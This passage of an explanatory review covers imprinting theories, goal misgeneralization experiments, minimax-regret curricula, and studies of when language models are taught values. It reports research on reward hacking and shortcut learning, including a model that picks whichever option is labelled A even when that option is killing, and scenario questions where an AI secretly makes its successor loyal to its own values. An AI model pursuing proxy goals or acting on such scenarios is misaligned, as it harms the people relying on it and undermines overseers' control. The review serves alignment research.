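Cannell proposes a similar theory, "correlation-guided proxy matching", in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*. He divides the brain into an older part, where much is inborn, and a newer part, which learns nearly everything. The older part contains a simple detector for something like "mother". As the newer part learns about the world, it forms its own, much better representation of her. For a while the detector and the representation are active at the same moments. This correlation allows the brain to find the learned representation and connect it to the inborn response, and the representation then takes over from the detector.

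In Byrnes's model, the detector trains a separate predictor, which then stays fixed. In Cannell's, the detector only has to identify a concept that is forming anyway, and the response keeps improving as the animal learns more about its mother. The two have discussed their theories at length and think they mostly agree.

Both need the learned predictor to become more accurate than the inborn detector that trains it. Cannell asks whether this is possible, and compares it to training an accurate cat detector on photographs labelled by a bad one. Learning can remove the inborn detector's random errors but not its consistent ones. Suppose a chick's detector fires 90% of the time when the hen is in view and 10% of the time when a branch sways. A predictor that learns the average will score the hen at 0.9 and the branch at 0.1, so it can tell them apart every time even though the detector is wrong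 one time in ten. But if the detector also fires 90% of the time at a duck, the predictor will score ducks at 0.9 too, however long it trains.

Cannell's remedy is to have the learned circuit reject anything unlike the examples it was trained on during the sensitive period. A chick raised by a hen would then ignore a duck it met later, because the duck would not resemble anything the chick saw during that period. The remedy would not help a chick that had met only the duck.

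The evidence from chicks supports the idea that a crude detector guides them to the object they learn, but not that the detector stops working straight afterwards. A chick that has imprinted on a box is still drawn to hens, so the inborn preference must remain active for at least some days.

Cannell extends the theory to sexual attraction, anger, jealousy and empathy, where it has much less support. Turner objects that in imprinting the animal can see the thing it is supposed to find, and asks what simple signal could pick out an idea such as "someone is cheating me". Cannell's best answer is that attachments could build on one another. In jealousy, he suggests, sexual attraction first attaches to a particular person, and inborn responses to smiles, glances and touch then pick out the learned idea that this person is attracted to someone else. This could link inborn cues to an abstract concept,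 but nobody has shown that the brain works this way, and the match could go wrong at each added step.

Cannell also proposes a version for AI. Developers would first train some agents in a simulated world and search their networks for the circuits that represent what other agents want. They would cut out these circuits and use them as the crude detector in a new generation of agents, whose goals would gradually shift from gaining control over their own future to helping others. Evolution could not copy a learned circuit from one brain to another. The plan depends on finding the right circuits, which Turner thought nobody could do before training. Cannell would look for them after training, in agents that stay inside the simulation. He admits that the shift from selfish to altruistic goals would be hard to balance.

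### What if the learner's concepts keep changing?

A predictor that has stopped learning depends on its inputs keeping their meaning. In the invented example, the chick's predictor gave a weight of 0.5 to the signal for a red comb. If the chick's visual system keeps developing and the same neurons come to respond to anything red, the unchanged predictor will give a red ball a score of 0.5, the same score it gives a hen whose comb is hidden.

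Byrnes thinks this could be a problem but isn't sure. Artificial networks are known to lose old abilities when they learn new ones, and this seems to happen much less in brains.

One fix would be to train the predictor on its own output. Whenever it was more than 95% confident that the animal was looking at its mother, it would adjust itself to be completely confident, and so keep up with gradual changes in how the brain represented her. Byrnes suggests that this might work, or might slowly lead the predictor to respond to meaningless patterns. No independent signal would remain to correct its mistakes. If each self-adjustment had a 1% chance of introducing a lasting mistake, the chance of at least one after 100 adjustments would be 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

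People clearly can keep a preference when its object changes or when they learn more about it. Parents keep loving a child who looks less like a baby every year, and children keep loving dogs after learning that dogs are made of cells. Pope thinks this is because people never replace one picture of the world with another. Someone who has studied biology still thinks of a dog as a dog nearly all the time, because thinking of it as a collection of cells is rarely useful. If he is right, a preference can survive new knowledge as long as the old concept stays in use alongside the new one.

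For an AI system, this gives some reason to worry that further training after a preference has formed could change the concepts the preference depends on. An outside check would help. Chicks may have one in their attraction to hens, which develops slowly and doesn't depend on what they have already learned.

### A network that finds a word in an unknown alphabet

A machine experiment has shown that a designer can specify a concept without knowing how the learner will perceive it. *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem* (Pickett, Nain and colleagues, 2024) begins with a beaver raised indoors since infancy. It built a "dam" out of household objects, although it had no branches or mud and nobody had taught it to build. The researchers wanted to know how an inborn drive could attach to materials the designer never foresaw.

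Their simplified version of the problem uses letters. A network sees a long sequence of images, each standing for one letter of an English text, and must later respond whenever the sequence spells the trigger word "fnord". It gets no labels matching images to letters. The researchers also scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, so the network could not rely on built-in knowledge about shapes.

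They built in a table of how often each letter follows another. In English, for example, the letter after a "t" is an "h" about 14% of the time. Frequencies of single letters would not have been enough. "H" and "l" each make up about 3.7% of the text, so a network could swap them with almost no change in the totals. A table of pairs would reveal the swap, because "th" is common and "tl" is rare.

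Training works on two neighbouring images at a time. The network first assigns each image a probability of being each of the 26 letters. The table then turns the probabilities for the first image into a prediction about the second:

P(second letter is y) = sum over all letters x of P(first letter is x) × P(y follows x)

If the network gives the first image a 0.8 probability of being "t", this adds 0.8 × 0.14, or about 0.11, to the predicted probability that the next letter is "h". Training then adjusts the network so that the table's prediction agrees with the probabilities the network assigns to the second image.

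The network could make the two agree by giving every image the same probabilities. To prevent this, Pickett and colleagues rewarded it only for predictions that singled out the right image. The reward can be understood in terms of two random draws. The first picks a letter from the prediction, and the second picks one of about a million images according to how strongly the network connects each with that letter. Training raises the chance of picking the image that really came next. A network that treated all images alike would pick the right one about once in a million tries.

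Most training runs got stuck with some letters confused, so the researchers started 64 networks from different random weights and, without using labels, kept the one that best fitted the table. They then tested it on new images, half of which spelled the trigger, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the network had to recognise | Letter-pair table | Better of two single-letter methods |
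|---|---|---|
| "Fnord" in handwriting | 99.9% | 69% |
| "Fnord" in photographs, with apples for "a", beds for "f" and so on | 85% | 56% |

The method worked almost as well for 2,000 other triggers, including strings of letters that never occurred in the training text. The network identified single handwritten letters correctly 82% of the time, about as often as an identical network trained with labels. With photographs, it identified only about 24% of single letters, compared with 33% for the network trained with labels and 4% for guessing. It still detected the trigger fairly well because it added up the evidence from five images.

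The result weakens the strongest reading of Turner's argument. A designer who doesn't know what a concept will look like, or which connections will represent it, can still pick it out by how it relates to other things. The chick's attraction to animal-like motion is somewhat similar, since it depends on how points move relative to one another and not on what they look like.

But the experiment avoids part of the problem that genes face, which is attaching a cue to a concept that another learning process has already put somewhere else. The network had 26 outputs, one reserved for each letter, and the table shaped its learning from the start so that each letter would end up at its reserved output. The researchers also took the table from the same source as the training text, English Wikipedia, and set how often the detector should expect the trigger, so both the cue and the conditions of use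 were unusually stable.

The table would be hard to extend to richer concepts, because a table of pairs for a vocabulary of 30,000 words would need 900 million entries. Pickett and colleagues suggest that a language model might replace the table. The network also only recognises its trigger. To produce a preference, a designer would have to connect the detector to a reward.

### Artificial agents that imprint

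To study imprinting, Justin Wood's group at Indiana University gave simulated agents a motive but no inborn idea of what to follow. In *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (Lee, Wood and Wood, 2021), each agent had a bird-like body in a virtual room, saw through a camera on its head, and learned from its own experience. Its main reward was for curiosity. It predicted what it would see after each movement, and the worse the prediction, the higher the reward. Each movement carried a small penalty.

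When ten agents grew up together, they learned to gather in a group. Agents that grew up alone did not, and they mostly ignored other agents when they later met them. Agents with a very weak curiosity reward also did not learn to gather. In the imprinting experiment, each agent first lived alone with one object that moved at random. Agents later spent more time near that object than near one with a different colour or shape.

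A taste for the unpredictable can produce a preference for the familiar. The moving object was the least predictable thing in a bare room, so the agents learned to approach it, and they kept approaching it after the researchers switched learning off. Lee and colleagues argue that this step is essential, because an agent that went on learning would get used to the object and look for something new. That is very likely true of this design, but they switched learning off before the test in all five experiments, so they didn't observe what an agent would do if it kept learning.

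The step resembles the end of adjustments in Byrnes's model, where a gosling stops learning so that it stays attached to its mother. But a curious agent stops because its own motive would otherwise destroy a habit it needs to keep.

Two years later, the group compared agents directly with living chicks in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023). The chick data came from birds that Wood had hatched in darkness and raised alone in chambers with screens on two walls. For a week, each chick saw only one object, a virtual one that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. The researchers then built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine and trained 312 agents there. Each agent used one of three types of curiosity, and the agents started from different random weights.

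In one test, the animal or agent chose between the familiar object and a blank screen. In a harder test, it chose between the familiar object, usually shown from a new angle, and an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour, shown from the familiar angle. On most of these harder trials, the unfamiliar object was closer, pixel by pixel, to the remembered image than the familiar object was.

| Result | Chicks | Agents |
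|---|---|---|
| Individuals that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Average time near the familiar object instead of the blank screen | 88% | 59% |
| Individuals that recognised the object from new angles | 87% | 5% |

In the harder test, 21% of the agents reliably preferred the wrong object. They had apparently learned to prefer a particular view of the right object instead of the object itself. A chick that did this would fail to recognize its mother whenever she turned around.

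The agents failed this test of reliable formation. Although they had the same design and surroundings, random differences in their starting weights and later experience led them to behave differently. The type of curiosity also mattered. Agents with one type spent an average of 67% of their time near the familiar object, while agents with another spent exactly 50%, as expected by chance.

The agents' visual systems were very small, with only two processing layers, so these figures are weak evidence of what a larger system could do. Pak and colleagues doubt that vision was the main problem, because similar networks had learned to recognise objects from new angles in the same kind of chamber. They suspect the problem lay in the parts of the agent that handle memory and decisions.

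The agents also lacked the inborn part of imprinting. A chick hatches with an attraction to certain kinds of object, and in Byrnes's and Cannell's models this attraction determines what the learning system attaches to. The agents were attracted to whatever they could not predict, which early in training could be almost anything, including a view of a corner while turning round. A direct test would give half the agents a crude detector for moving objects that supplied a teaching signal for a limited time, then count how many in each half imprinted. If the models are right, the agents with the detector should resemble one another much more closely, as the chicks did.

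## Can a training curriculum stop an agent from learning the wrong goal?

The artificial agents that came to prefer one view of an object had seen it only from a narrow range of angles, so little in their experience distinguished the view from the object. The same problem can arise when developers train an agent with an explicit reward.

Suppose a simulated mouse earns a reward of 1 for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner of nearly every maze it trains in. Going to that corner then earns almost the same reward as finding the cheese. If the mouse learns to go to the corner, its developers may not notice until someone moves the cheese and the mouse still navigates the maze well but goes to the empty corner.

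This is goal misgeneralization. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which developers give a system an imperfect version of the goal they intend. The mouse's reward was correct in every maze, but in training the corner was a proxy cue for the cheese, with a validity close to 1.

### The first demonstrations

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; final version 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents learning the wrong goal. In one game, an agent had to dodge enemies to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

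They also trained a mouse on mazes with cheese in one corner, with the result described above. Another agent, which had learned to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, so this choice was wrong only if the developers had intended it to follow shape.

In a fourth game, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it usually collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy, such as collecting keys, when it is simpler than the real goal or comes up more often.

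*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It trained beside an expert bot and learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe its own reward. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. An agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can therefore do more harm than one that loses its skills.

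In another of their games, agents collected apples while monsters chased them, and could pick up shields for protection. Some agents trained only on short episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, these agents kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. Their training contained evidence against this goal, because they had never received a reward for a shield, but overvaluing shields had barely reduced their reward. Agents that trained on longer episodes did not do this.

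Language models can do something similar without any further training. Shah and colleagues gave a model called Gopher ten examples of arithmetic problems in which it had to ask the user for two unknown values. When they then asked it for 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?"

### Why ordinary training can miss the mistake

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues analysed when training can leave such a mistake in place. They call each maze, with its walls and starting positions, a level. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and its return is the total reward it earns, with later rewards counting slightly less.

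In some levels the goals agree, meaning that every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. Mazes with the cheese in the corner are an example. A level separates the goals by C if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true return by more than C. One such policy is enough, because a mouse following a different one might happen to run into the cheese on its way to the corner.

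Ordinary training is meant to maximize the average return over a fixed mix of levels. It rarely finds the best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that it gets within a small ε of the best average. The share of levels that separate the goals is α in training and a larger β in deployment. V(π, mix) is the average true return of policy π on a mix of levels, and V*(mix) is the best average any policy could achieve.

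Their first theorem is that, with returns scaled from 0 to 1, if α ≤ ε there is a policy π that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and for which

V(π, training) ≥ V*(training) − ε, but V(π, deployment) < V*(deployment) − βC.

The proof constructs a policy that always pursues the proxy goal. This policy loses nothing where the goals agree and at most 1 where they differ, so its average loss in training is at most α.

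Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, and the corner-seeking mouse loses the full return of 1 in each of them. Its average loss is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. If training stops once a policy's average return is within 0.02 of the best, it may never correct this mouse. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of deployment mazes, the same mouse's average loss is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

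The theorem proves only that ordinary training can accept such a policy. Whether training produces one depends on which goal the system learns more easily. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a related result that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralization.

### Training against an adversary

The alternative is to let a second program, the adversary, choose the training levels. It looks for levels where the agent has high regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own:

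G(π, level) = V*(level) − V(π, level).

The agent then trains to make its regret as small as possible on whatever mix of levels the adversary picks. In symbols, it looks for the policy that achieves

min over π of (max over all mixes of G(π, mix)).

Decision theorists call this minimax regret. Against the corner-seeking mouse, the adversary would choose only mazes with the cheese outside the corner, raising the mouse's average loss from 0.01 to 1. The adversary can do this without being told that the corner is a proxy. If the mouse learned to find the cheese everywhere except beside the bottom wall, the adversary would switch to mazes with the cheese there.

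The second theorem is that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, then

V(π, deployment) ≥ V*(deployment) − ε,

however rare the separating levels were in the original training mix. The adversary could have chosen the deployment mix, so the agent's regret there cannot exceed its worst case. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle act perfectly in every one, so the lowest achievable worst case is zero. The agent's regret in deployment is therefore at most ε. With ε at 0.02, the mouse would lose at most 0.02 in deployment instead of 0.9.

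This is a very demanding standard. A mouse that fails completely in one maze in a million still has a worst-case regret of 1, because the adversary can choose that maze every time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that any policy within ε of the best on every possible mix of levels must have a worst-case regret within ε of the lowest achievable, so there is no easier way to get that guarantee.

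An adversary that chose the levels with the lowest return would not work, because it would choose impossible ones. When the researchers tried this with the cheese-in-the-corner mazes, about 80% of the adversary's stored levels usually had cheese that the mouse could not reach, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary mazes. Regret avoids this problem because the agent's regret is zero in an impossible maze, where no agent could do better.

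### Results in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three simulated worlds, each a 13-by-13-square maze. They varied the share of separating levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested the agents on levels nearly all of which separated the goals. The last column of the table gives the approximate share that ordinary training needed for agents to reliably learn the intended goal.

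| World | Goals agree | Goals separate | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still performed well where the goals agreed. Where the goals differed, they competently pursued the proxy, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than failed to learn.

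The researchers compared ordinary training with two adversarial methods. Prioritized level replay stores the highest-regret levels it has found and trains the agent on them again. ACCEL also creates similar levels by making small changes to the stored ones, such as moving a wall. Both methods need the best possible return in a level to calculate regret. The researchers either computed it exactly, which is feasible in small mazes, or used the highest return the agent had achieved in that level.

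In the corner world, every adversarial method trained agents to find the cheese when only 1% of levels distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three worlds at every share of these levels above zero, even one in 100,000. Training ordinary agents for longer helped a little in the dish world. But when levels that distinguished the goals were very rare, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training achieved less than 200 million steps of most adversarial methods.

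The adversarial methods sometimes failed. Prioritized replay can store a separating level only after encountering one, so it became less effective as these levels became rarer and could not help when there were none. In the main ACCEL experiments, the edits did not move the cheese away from the corner. When the researchers allowed edits that did, ACCEL succeeded even with no separating levels in the original mix.

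In the keys-and-chests world, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. When chests are scarce, an agent rarely gets a high return by luck, so its best return so far is a poor estimate of the best possible return. For example, if an agent gets 0.4 in a level where its best return so far is 0.45 and the best possible is 0.9, its true regret is 0.5 but its estimated regret is only 0.05. The adversary will then probably discard the level, even though the agent still needs to train on it.

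Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one mouse from each training condition in a single maze, placing the cheese in 122 positions in turn. Mice trained with the better methods found the cheese in more positions, but some still missed it in a few.

We can infer little about other systems from the exact percentages. In the dish world, for example, the researchers made the proxy easier to learn by showing the agent the dish in six layers of its input and the cheese in only one. With a single layer for each, even ordinary training was fairly robust.

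### Can developers separate the goals, and is the reward right when they do?

The method assumes that developers can create situations in which the intended and wrong goals lead to different behavior. In a maze, they only have to move the cheese. They may not need to cover every possibility, because some adversarial methods still helped when the levels that distinguished the goals placed the cheese only in a region near the corner. But a developer who has not thought of the relevant difference may build a simulator that cannot produce it.

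Researchers are developing ways to generate or select training situations for language models. *TRACE* (2026) gives a language model a description of another model's failures and has it write a training environment that teaches the missing skill. This could produce separating situations, but only after someone has observed the failure. *Actor-Curator* (2026) automatically chooses training problems to improve performance, not to distinguish between goals. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) proposes adding small, irrelevant details to training environments to help language-model agents handle unfamiliar tasks. These details might also break accidental links between a surface feature and reward.

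Regret is also hard to estimate. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) explains that it can't be calculated exactly in complex environments, because that would require already having the best policy. Its curriculum instead favours levels that the agent solves some of the time. This could be a poor choice for preventing goal misgeneralization, since a mouse that always goes to the corner may never solve the mazes it most needs to train on. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) finds that existing estimates miss challenging levels. It proposes a better estimate and a way of generating levels that together outperform earlier methods, especially in larger environments.

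The reward also has to be correct in the situations that separate the intended goal from the wrong one. A developer who wants truthful answers would need questions on which the true answer differs from the one that raters like. If the raters cannot check the facts, they may reward the false answer. A truthful assistant would then have high regret on these questions, so the adversary would choose more of them and train the assistant to please the raters. A reward error that did little damage while it was rare could then affect a large part of training.

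Even an accurate measure of regret doesn't show whether an outcome is harmful. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that an agent can fall short of the best possible result and still be better than no agent. Suppose an agent achieves 0.5 where 1 is possible. If people would have had 0.2 without it, the agent has helped them, but if they would have had 0.9, it has done harm. Its regret is 0.5 in both cases, so regret doesn't lead the adversary to prioritize the harmful one. Marklund and colleagues propose measuring how far an agent undoes the benefits of past human activity, or other conditions that people value.

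### Evolution relied on the world to keep cue and target together

Chicks did not evolve under a curriculum designed to teach them the difference between hens and other moving objects. If they rarely met such objects, mistaking one for a hen would have had little effect on average fitness, much as the misplaced cheese had little effect on the mouse's average return. The chick's response therefore works only while the cue and the target occur together, which is why animals depend on the conditions that make a cue reliable.

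The adversarial curriculum deliberately separates the target from its proxies, so that an agent can succeed only by learning the target. The closest biological case is Dunlap and Stephens's experiment with fruit flies, which evolved to learn better from whichever cue the experimenters kept reliable. But that cue was still a proxy, and it would have misled the flies if the experimenters had later made it unreliable.

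A curriculum can teach an agent to pursue the target directly only if the agent can detect it. The mouse can see the cheese, but a child can't see genetic kinship and has to rely on some cue. An AI system that can't tell whether a statement is true would have the same difficulty, however carefully its developers chose the training questions.

The proof of the second theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole level. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two identical doors and the mouse can open only one. The best it can do is guess, so its average regret is 0.5. Because the adversary can always force this regret, a mouse could also have a regret of 0.5 in ordinary mazes and still have the lowest possible worst-case regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues account for this with a weaker guarantee, and suggest that a refinement of minimax regret could fix the problem.

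### Tests on larger systems in 2026

Recent experiments have reproduced the problem in language models, but no one seems to have tested yet whether a regret-based adversary prevents it there. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a close equivalent of the maze. They trained some models on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A, and others on the same problems with the options shuffled. A model that always chose A would earn full reward on the first set but be right only about a quarter of the time on the second.

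The researchers then tested the models on shuffled problems. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 31% after training on the first version and chose A 94% of the time. It scored 82% when it was trained on shuffled problems instead. Larger models in the Qwen family, up to 14 billion parameters, mostly did not rely on the shortcut. Size alone cannot explain the difference, because a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, slightly smaller than the Llama model, did not rely on it either. All of these models are far smaller than the leading ones of 2026.

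Some models still worked out the right answer before choosing A. One model correctly calculated that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, and then answered A. It could still solve the problem, but no longer used the result to choose its answer.

The habit also spread to other subjects. Mishra and colleagues asked a small Qwen model to choose between earning money by killing people and through honest work. It chose killing in 84% of 50 attempts when killing was option A, and never when it was option B. This was only one question, but swapping the options shows that the model was choosing by position and had not come to prefer killing.

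*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a milder version of the keys-and-chests result. A language-model agent in a grid world always fetched a key when it needed one to open a door. But goal-like objects that served no purpose also affected its route, perhaps because keys usually mean progress in the games described in its training data. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built language models that failed to generalize. Further training on questions with one label reduced the models' accuracy to zero on the same questions with a different label.

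Separating the goals after a model has learned the wrong one may not fully correct the model. Mishra and colleagues took models that had learned to choose option A and gave them 200 more training steps on shuffled problems. Some recovered almost completely on mathematics, but others kept some of their preference for A. After retraining, the small Qwen model still chose killing 70% of the time when it was option A.

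Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect in maze agents that learned to reach one coloured shape and then another. They trained 108 agents in this part of the study, 96 of them in two stages. Agents often continued to value features of the first object after the second stage, even when those features no longer mattered. They also learned less about the second object's new features if the two objects had a feature in common. For example, an agent that learned to reach a red diamond and then trained on a red cross could keep relying on red and learn little about crosses. Reversing the order of training could change which objects the agent preferred at the end.

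Abdel Sadek and colleagues used their adversary from the start of training, so their results do not show how well it would work on an agent that had already learned to go to the corner.

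## Does it matter when a language model is taught its values?

Many of Brown and Young's maze agents kept valuing features of the first object they had learned to reach, even after further training made those features irrelevant. Language models also learn in a fixed order, and they have already absorbed attitudes from their pretraining text by the time most developers start teaching them values, in post-training. A chick with nothing to imprint on usually loses the ability to imprint within days. If language models have a similar sensitive period, post-training may come too late to teach them values.

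### Critical periods in vision networks

Early work on this question concerned image recognition. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, tested whether artificial networks respond to poor early vision as children do. A child whose cataract goes untreated for too long may never see sharply with that eye. The researchers blurred every training image for the first part of training, then trained the network on sharp images for 160 more passes through the data. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network still made more errors than one trained on sharp images from the start, up to three times as many.

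They also blurred the images for just 40 passes, starting at different points in training. The blur did the most damage when it began around the 30th pass, and little or none when it began later on.

Networks that started with upside-down images or shuffled labels, however, recovered soon after training returned to normal. Random noise did less lasting harm than blur, probably because a network learns nothing from noise but learns from blur that images have no fine detail. A follow-up, *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023), found critical periods in a much simpler kind of network.

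People who take up a second language after early childhood usually find it harder, and people who stop hearing their first language after that age usually keep it. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) found that language models do not develop this kind of critical period by default. The researchers could produce one by making the models' weights harder to change partway through training. This is a little like the chick's sensitive period, which depends on a hormone as well as on experience.

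So a network can lose the ability to learn some things but still learn others. Values might be more like the shuffled labels than the blur, since teaching them mostly means attaching different responses to situations the model can already recognise. If so, they could be taught at any point in training. This is only an analogy, but three experiments published in 2026 tested the timing directly.

### How pretraining text portrays AI

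Many stories and articles on the internet describe AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained to predict this text might learn that AIs behave badly, and then behave that way when told that it is an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. The models read about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and differed mainly in what their training text contained about AI.

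To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 4,174 questions that each put an AI in a difficult situation and offered a good and a bad action. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own values. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers also generated documents about AIs in similar situations, such as news articles and film summaries. These documents made up about 1% of the training text for two of the models. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

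| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones, even on questions that no document was written to match. Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it, and a model trained on almost no text about AI gets no such examples.

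The effect shrank after post-training but did not disappear. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a behaviour may be easier to remove in post-training if the model already represents it clearly.

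Timing made little difference. After post-training, a model that had read the good documents throughout pretraining chose the bad action 13.2% of the time. A model that had read about a tenth as many, all in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining, did so 15.2% of the time. The researchers trained each model only once, so the two-point gap could easily be due to chance.

These results come from multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, and many of the documents described similar situations. The experiment therefore shows that teaching values late can work when the test resembles the training. It is weaker evidence about whether the effect would carry over to unfamiliar situations.

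### Safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, studied refusals instead. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, beginning with text that a classifier had marked as safe. At a chosen point, they started adding safety data, which included harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger and harmful requests paired with polite refusals. In some versions, they also put a special tag in harmful text.

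One model was trained on safety data from the start of pretraining, another after 20% of pretraining, and a third after 60%. A fourth was trained only on safe text throughout. The researchers measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

The best starting point depended on how the model produced its answers. Under ordinary decoding, which picks each token from the few most likely ones, starting at 20% or 60% generally gave the safest models. Before post-training, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe, because it had seen no harmful material and so hadn't learned to treat it differently.

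The researchers also tried guided decoding, which drops any draft answer that the model predicts is likely to lead to the harmful-content tag. With this method, teaching values from the start of training usually worked best. The models taught earliest also separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in their internal activity, which may be why the tag was a better guide for them.

Sam and colleagues suggest that under ordinary decoding a model benefits from learning how language and the world work before it learns what to refuse. The amount of safety data could also explain the results. A model that received safety data from the start of training saw it over all 600 billion tokens, while one that started 20% of the way through saw it over 480 billion, and one that started at 60% saw it over 240 billion. The researchers point out that more safety data did not consistently make models safer,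 so quantity alone cannot explain the results. But a moderate amount could be better than a large one, regardless of when it is introduced.

### Value reflections from the first token

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) controlled for quantity. They wrote a constitution, a document that sets out how an assistant should behave, and had another language model write reflections based on it. Each reflection responds in the first person to a web page, for example by explaining what is wrong with a harmful passage. They inserted reflections into about 10% of the pretraining documents, half of which were harmful and half harmless. The reflections averaged about 50 tokens, so they added only roughly half a percent to the text.

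In the early version, reflections appeared from the first token to the last. In the late version, the model read ordinary text until midtraining and then received the same reflections. All the models went through the same post-training.

The main test used moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. It can report them, or hide them so patients keep getting the drug. The table shows the early version's lead over the late version, in percentage points.

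| Test | Smaller model (1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens) | Larger model (3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the risky choice in unseen dilemmas | about 4 | 19 |
| Hard questions about the constitution | about 7 | 14 |

The larger late model did no better on the dilemmas than a model with no reflections. The early models ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the others put learning and creativity first.

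The models did not need an early start to learn to refuse harmful requests. Every version trained with reflections complied with such requests less often than the models trained without them, and the version that started on reflections late did as well as the one that started early, or slightly better.

The growth from 4 points to 19 is an encouraging sign that the method might work on much larger models, but it comes from only two model sizes, with one training run for each version. The larger model was also trained on five times as much text, so it is unclear whether size or the extra text caused the growth. The researchers measured which option a model assigned a higher probability, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they answer freely.

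### Why the results seem to conflict

Sam and colleagues found that it often helps to wait before teaching a model its values, while Minder and colleagues found that it is better to start at once. Comparing the outcomes resolves most of the conflict.

| Experiment | Outcome | Same amount of special data in each version? | Best timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Choices in AI scenarios | No, about a tenth as much in the late versions | Throughout, by a small margin |
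| Sam and colleagues | Harmful compliance, ordinary decoding | No, less with a later start | From 20% or 60% |
| Minder and colleagues | Harmful compliance | Yes | Late, or throughout with a repeat at the end |
| Minder and colleagues | Choices in unseen moral dilemmas | Yes | Throughout |

Neither of the last two experiments found that training had to start early, at least on what they both measured. Minder and colleagues think that recent practice may strengthen refusals. Choosing well in an unfamiliar dilemma probably depends on something broader that takes longer to build, and Sam and colleagues did not test it.

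The two experiments also differed in what the models trained on before their safety data began. Minder's late model trained on the ordinary web, including harmful pages. Sam's models trained only on safe text, so delaying their safety data also kept harmful text out of their early training.

None of the three experiments shows that a sensitive period closes, because the models that started early kept receiving the special data until the end of pretraining. A chick, by contrast, can keep a preference for an object it saw only on its first day. The equivalent test would give one model all its reflections in the first fifth of pretraining and give other models the same reflections in the second fifth, the third, and so on, much as Achille and colleagues moved their period of blur. Until someone does this, the early model's advantage could come from spreading the data out rather than from starting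 early.

### Connecting early values to the assistant

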